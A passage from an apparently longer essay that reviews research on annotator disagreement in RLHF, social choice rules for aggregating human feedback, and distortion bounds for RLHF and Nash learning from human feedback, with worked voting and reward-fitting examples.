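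Most of these are differences of taste or interpretation. When a user asks a chatbot to pretend to be a database server, one annotator may want a description of a server and another may want a command prompt. Even the errors category includes some differences of judgement, because annotators who notice the same mistake can differ about how much it matters. But Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators. When three of the researchers labelled the same new examples, they agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58).

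Standard reward models mostly failed to reflect the disagreement. One model trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings scored the preferred response 1.57 points higher on average when annotators agreed. The gap shrank somewhat, to 1.22, when they disagreed, but it was 1.34 on the disputed pairs with strong preferences on both sides. Zhang and colleagues' models, which predict a distribution and are trained on every annotator's label, were better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones. The improvement was 0.16 in AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. This is more direct evidence for distributional models than the jailbreak test, because here the disagreement is between people.

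Some disagreement depends on how the question is asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 HH-RLHF items twice, once by comparing two responses and once by rating each separately. The items they disagreed about most in each format overlapped by only 25%. Because only two students judged each item, chance alone would make these sets differ considerably. Still, a model that predicts disagreement from the text of a response may also be learning effects of the labelling format.

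A comparison also forces annotators to choose even when they would be happy with either response. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses as acceptable or not. Three people judged each prompt, and on 79% of the 107 prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two people. For example, a person might accept both 1957 and 1963 as the year Malaysia became independent, since Malaya gained independence in 1957 and the present federation was formed in 1963. Chua and colleagues see the 79% figure as a sign of coexisting cultural perspectives, but participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would produce about 80%. The study does show that people often find several answers acceptable. A split vote between two acceptable answers matters much less than a split over whether an answer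 is harmful.

### Answers that may not be preferences

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check that an annotator's answer reflects a preference before modelling how preferences vary. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that many form a view only when asked. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators do the same.

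Some of their examples are hard to explain otherwise. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings from many countries, one annotator gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, another annotator rated a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0. Such extremes are not typical. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 71% of the differences between an annotator's two ratings were at most 15 points, and 17% were more than 30.

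Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether annotators' inconsistency affects the final labels by giving each PluriHarms annotator an inconsistency score. The score divides the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected if the same person's ratings were grouped at random. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. They report that removing the less consistent half flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts when five annotators judged each one.

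The 18.6% figure probably overstates the effect. In the paper's appendix, 17 prompts changed label when only the consistent half judged, and 11 did when only the inconsistent half judged. The figure may be the sum of the two. If so, removing inconsistent annotators flipped about 11% of labels. The score is also a poor test of whether someone has real preferences. A person who carefully distinguishes mild from serious privacy violations will have high variance within that theme, so the filter may remove discerning annotators along with careless ones.

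By the same measure, most annotators were more consistent than the random baseline. There was no separate cluster of bad annotators, and age, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. The evidence suggests that some of the spread in a distributional reward model comes from individuals who would answer differently if asked again, but it does not support treating RLHF data as mostly noise.

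### Different causes, different remedies

A reward model can give two responses the same standard deviation when the reasons for the disagreement have nothing in common. The reason determines what the developer should do:

- If annotators missed an error, more labels or better fact-checking will help, and averaging is reasonable.
- If the prompt is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask what the user meant. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges often penalise this, so the developer may have to change the evaluation too.
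- If people want different lengths or formats, the chatbot can adapt to each user. A risk-averse reward would instead push everyone toward an answer that nobody much dislikes.
- If annotators have no real opinion, the developer can offer a "no preference" option or give their answers less weight.
- If they understand "helpful" differently, say as informative or as comforting, the developer should rewrite the instructions.

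Asking the same annotators again separates some of these cases. If annotators split 60–40 on a pair because each chooses at random with those odds, they will repeat their earlier choices 52% of the time on average. If the split reflects settled views, they will all repeat them. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labelling job would add $250. The check doesn't catch an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "comforting", because that annotator's answers are consistent.

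Some disagreements will remain even when the prompts and instructions are clear and annotators are asked again. Each user can have the length or tone they prefer, but answering a dangerous question the way one person prefers can harm someone else, so the developer still has to choose a rule for combining views on whether a chatbot should answer.

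## Choosing the aggregation rule: what social choice theory adds

Social choice theory studies how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that AI developers should draw on this field because RLHF already involves collective choices, such as who gives feedback and how that feedback is combined. They want developers to make these choices deliberately and openly, and expect the resulting systems to be fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect the systems to be more accurate, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important.

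### What developers would have to decide

To choose who gives feedback, they would draw a representative sample of everyone the system affects, as the organisers of citizens' assemblies do. The people affected could also elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT instead favoured people who agreed with its researchers.

Feedback should take a form that is natural to give, informative about what people value, and usable in training. Sorting responses alphabetically, for example, would be easy to do and to train on, but would reveal nothing about anyone's values. Conitzer and colleagues suggest letting people choose between comparisons, ratings and written comments. A language model would convert the comments into ratings, and the developer would have to check that it did so accurately.

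The alternatives people choose among could be probability distributions over responses rather than single responses, or a rule could pick several answers and merge them into one reply. This might suit controversial questions, where any one answer leaves out part of the debate.

The simplest proposal for aggregating preferences is to have several people rank the same responses, then merge their rankings with an explicit voting rule before fitting the reward model. With five people per prompt, labelling costs about five times as much. A cheaper proposal is to train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, then combine its predictions for a representative population. But Ali and colleagues found substantial disagreement within every demographic group they studied, so predictions based on such characteristics would miss much of that disagreement. Conitzer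 and colleagues did not test any of these proposals.

The rule also affects whether people answer honestly. Suppose an annotator thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. Reporting 0 instead of 3 lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to what the annotator wants. The median is 6 either way, so using it removes this reason to exaggerate.

### Are preferences the right thing to combine?

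Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that preferences are the wrong target, even with a better voting rule. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The vote measures what users would enjoy but leaves out the claims of the stories' writers. Similarly, if most annotators overlook some form of discrimination, a majority vote on what is harmful will not count it as harmful.

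Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should instead follow standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. People's stated preferences would then be evidence about the standards. They point out that RLHF often works this way already, because an annotator who judges whether a response is harmless isn't reporting a personal taste.

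Defenders of social choice can reply that people disagree about standards too, so someone still needs a procedure for settling those disagreements. The theory also covers judgements, grades and approvals, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating written principles as the voters. Some remedies that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose are themselves aggregation rules, such as a veto for copyright holders or extra weight for the people most exposed to a harm.

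I think this reply rebuts the claim that aggregation is the wrong tool, but not the whole objection. A voting rule takes the voters and the question as given, so no theorem about the rule shows that the developer should have asked the authors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues correctly argue that a rule's output does not define what is right, but a developer can accept that and still need a rule.

### Twenty-three voters and three winners

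Even with the right voters and the right question, the result can depend entirely on the rule. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and transfers its six votes to those voters' second choices. A then beats B by 12 to 11.

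A third rule, ranked pairs, uses head-to-head majorities. Voters prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8. These majorities form a cycle, so no ranking can agree with all three. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest one, A over B, and B wins.

The standard reward fit ranks options by Borda count, so C would get the highest reward. It would lead B by only about 0.06, though, and a majority prefers B to C.

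Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule avoids all such difficulties. Suppose we want a rule that turns any set of individual rankings of at least three options into a consistent group ranking. If everyone prefers X to Y, the group should too. Other options should not affect how the group ranks X and Y, a condition Maskin considers too strict. Arrow showed that only a dictatorship meets these conditions, where the group always adopts the strict preferences of one fixed person. Conitzer and colleagues say the usual response is to relax the last condition, as Borda does.

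A rule can also return a lottery instead of a single winner. The maximal lottery here picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. B loses to A by one vote and C beats A by seven, so the lottery's average margin against A is 7/11 × (−1) + 1/11 × 7 = 0. Its average margins against B and C are also zero, so no other choice, fixed or random, beats it on average. If one option beat every other by majority, it would get all the probability.

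Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies this idea to language models. The developer fits a model that predicts which of two responses people prefer, then trains the policy against versions of itself until no rival policy would beat it. A penalty keeps the policy and its rivals close to the reference policy. Without that penalty, a policy trained on the 23 voters would answer B about 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%.

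Adding exact copies of a response doesn't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are. Randomness is also a problem when one of the answers is dangerous. If C were instructions for something harmful, a user who asked 11 times would have about a 65% chance of seeing it. Lotteries are better suited to questions with several acceptable answers.

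### When the reward overrules everyone

When rewards are linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features of a response, the best-fitting reward function can violate even Arrow's unanimity condition, which looks like the easiest of his conditions to satisfy. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for Bradley-Terry and a broad family of similar losses.

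Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show why with a simpler example in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. It has one annotator and three responses with two features each. In the numerical version below, the annotator values the first feature at 0.5 per unit and the second at 1.

| Response | Features | Value to the annotator | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
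| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The annotator prefers *c* to *b*, but the fitted reward ranks *b* higher. The example limits the overall size of the two weights, so increasing one means reducing the other. Both comparisons involving *a* depend on a large difference in the first feature, so putting nearly all the weight on that feature reduces their loss the most. The small difference between *b* and *c* has too little influence on the fit to prevent the mistake.

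With several annotators, no explicit limit is necessary. When they disagree about a pair, a large reward gap produces a high loss on the labels of those who preferred the lower-reward option, so disagreement on some pairs restricts the weights available for others.

Taking majority labels first, as Xiao and colleagues suggested, doesn't fix this. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority can also overrule unanimous annotators. They propose a rule that builds a ranking from the top down. For each position, it considers only the responses that some choice of weights could put there without contradicting any unanimous preference, and it picks the one with the most majority wins. The procedure runs in polynomial time, but it requires data on which response the majority prefers in every pair and whether that preference is unanimous. A developer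 with one label per pair doesn't have this data.

A larger model can still fail in this way. Hollender and Kraiczy show that the failure can occur with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and with small neural networks of any fixed width whose parameters are bounded. Their counterexamples become more elaborate as the model grows, and the one for polynomials of degree 10 uses 112 responses.

They also show that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimity if the compared responses differ equally often in every direction of feature space and always by the same distance. Real data won't look like this, but developers could reweight comparisons to bring it closer.

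None of these results shows how often a trained reward model contradicts a unanimous preference. Large groups of people are rarely unanimous, but Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when the voters are a few written principles, because a response that is less helpful and more toxic than another could still get a higher reward.

### How much average utility can be lost?

Comparisons do not identify average utility, but a method that learns from them might still get close to the best achievable level. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how close using distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that in the worst case, users get half the average utility they could have had.

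They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, preferring a to b with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(u(a) − u(b)))). Here β measures how sharply choices follow utility. (It is unrelated to the β used earlier for the strength of training.) If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

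which is close to β/2 when β is large.

To see why, let β be 10, and suppose 4.8% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining users value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.01. The minority picks the special response nearly every time, and the majority picks against it only 52.5% of the time, so overall the special response wins half its comparisons. The other responses also win half of theirs, so the data don't show which response is special, even though its average utility is five times that of any other. A method can only guess which response is best, and with many responses it will almost always guess wrong.

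NLHF achieves exactly this floor, with or without a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference policy. Its policy wins at least half its comparisons with any permitted rival, including the one with the highest average utility, and this limits how much worse it can be. For RLHF without the limit, Gölz and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee:

| β | Chance that a response worth 1 beats one worth 0 | Floor, achieved by NLHF | Upper bound for RLHF |
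|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

With the limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β. An example with three responses again uses β = 10. Nearly all users value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but three in 10,000 value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Response c appears 10,000 times as often as a or b in the comparison data, so the rewards of a and b depend mostly on how often they beat c. Both rarely do, but b wins slightly more often because of the few users who prefer it, so it gets a higher reward than a.

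Now suppose the reference policy almost never produces c, and the trained policy must stay so close to it that it almost never produces c either. Training can then only choose between a and b, and it picks b. Average utility is more than 300 times lower than it would be with a.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that the distortion in such examples comes from a mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. The earlier paper, which shares an author (Haghtalab) with this one, had left open what happens when the two match. Oko and colleagues analyse RLHF with rewards clipped to a set range and find that, in a representative regime, distortion grows roughly as β × B, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency under the reference policy. Without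 mismatch, distortion is of order β, which is optimal up to a constant factor.

This seems to me a good answer to the exponential result. Developers avoid most of the mismatch if they sample the compared responses from the reference policy, but may not if they reuse comparisons of another model's responses. But Gölz and colleagues also show that RLHF's distortion can be unbounded when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. Matching the overall frequencies of responses may not remove that problem, because it comes from how the responses are paired.

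In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) estimated political groups' rewards for the answer options to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking on 20% of the questions and the top option on 9%. Survey options are a crude stand-in for chatbot responses, but the effect does occur outside contrived examples.

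The distortion results are worst cases over imagined populations and do not measure any deployed chatbot. They treat each prompt separately and assume all users share the same β. A guarantee of 5 for NLHF against 25 for RLHF doesn't mean NLHF users would be five times better off. In the Pell Grant example, where 80% of users don't want information about the grants, unconstrained NLHF omits it, as RLHF does.

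### What more information buys

Two comparisons from each person can reveal information that single comparisons cannot, however many people provide them. Suppose each user in the special-response example compares that response separately with two others, making independent errors. The special response wins both times for about 26% of users, compared with 25% for an ordinary response, because its enthusiasts choose it consistently. With enough users, a method could detect this difference. But RLHF and NLHF ignore which comparisons came from the same person, so collecting more per person would not lower their floor.

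Shirali and colleagues use this kind of information to correct direct preference optimization. They use pairs of comparisons by the same annotator to estimate how much the reward gap between two responses varies across people, and adjust the predicted choices accordingly. In a simulation with three types of user, the ordinary method favoured a compromise, while the corrected one moved toward the responses with the highest average reward. The correction does not recover the average exactly.

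A learner can recover average utility exactly if every type of user labels every pair. Shirali and colleagues do this by keeping only the pairs on which all types agree. Suppose the Pell Grant users consist of five equally large types, one low-income and four high-income, who choose according to Bradley-Terry. Their gains and losses add up to 10 − 4 = 6, so unanimous votes for including the information are e⁶ ≈ 403 times as common as unanimous votes against. Dividing the logarithm of that ratio by five gives the correct average utility of 1.2.

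This method discards about 99.5% of the labels in this example because the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and recovers the average must discard the disagreements. The method is also very sensitive to rare errors. If low-income users misclicked 1% of the time, the ratio would fall from 403 to about 1.8 and the estimated average from 1.2 to 0.12. If the developer can tell the types apart, fitting a reward model for each type and averaging them wastes fewer labels.

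Shirali and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on chatbot data with three simulated types, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Training on unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. But they resampled each pair's labels until the types agreed, and the comparison doesn't count the labels they discarded.

More information also lets developers aim for something other than the average. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. They report that one comparison per person cannot identify the more equal option, while two can identify the whole distribution of preferences under mild structural conditions. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can also help, and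 the time they take to answer may indicate how strongly they feel.

If the chatbot knows something about its users, it can also give them different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the β/2 guarantee to every group on a list fixed in advance, using one comparison per user. The guarantee compares each group's result with the best single policy for that group. The groups may overlap, which makes the problem harder because someone who is both young and low-income gets only one answer. Their method learns one policy that takes group membership as an input, whereas training a separate policy for every combination of 20 groups could require about a million. The number of comparisons the method needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but small groups still need a lot of data.

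In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under NLHF. In the Pell Grant case, the method would show the information to low-income users, provided the company listed them as a group and the chatbot could identify them. But the guarantee counts only the utility that users get from their own answers, so it doesn't protect other people whom those answers might harm.
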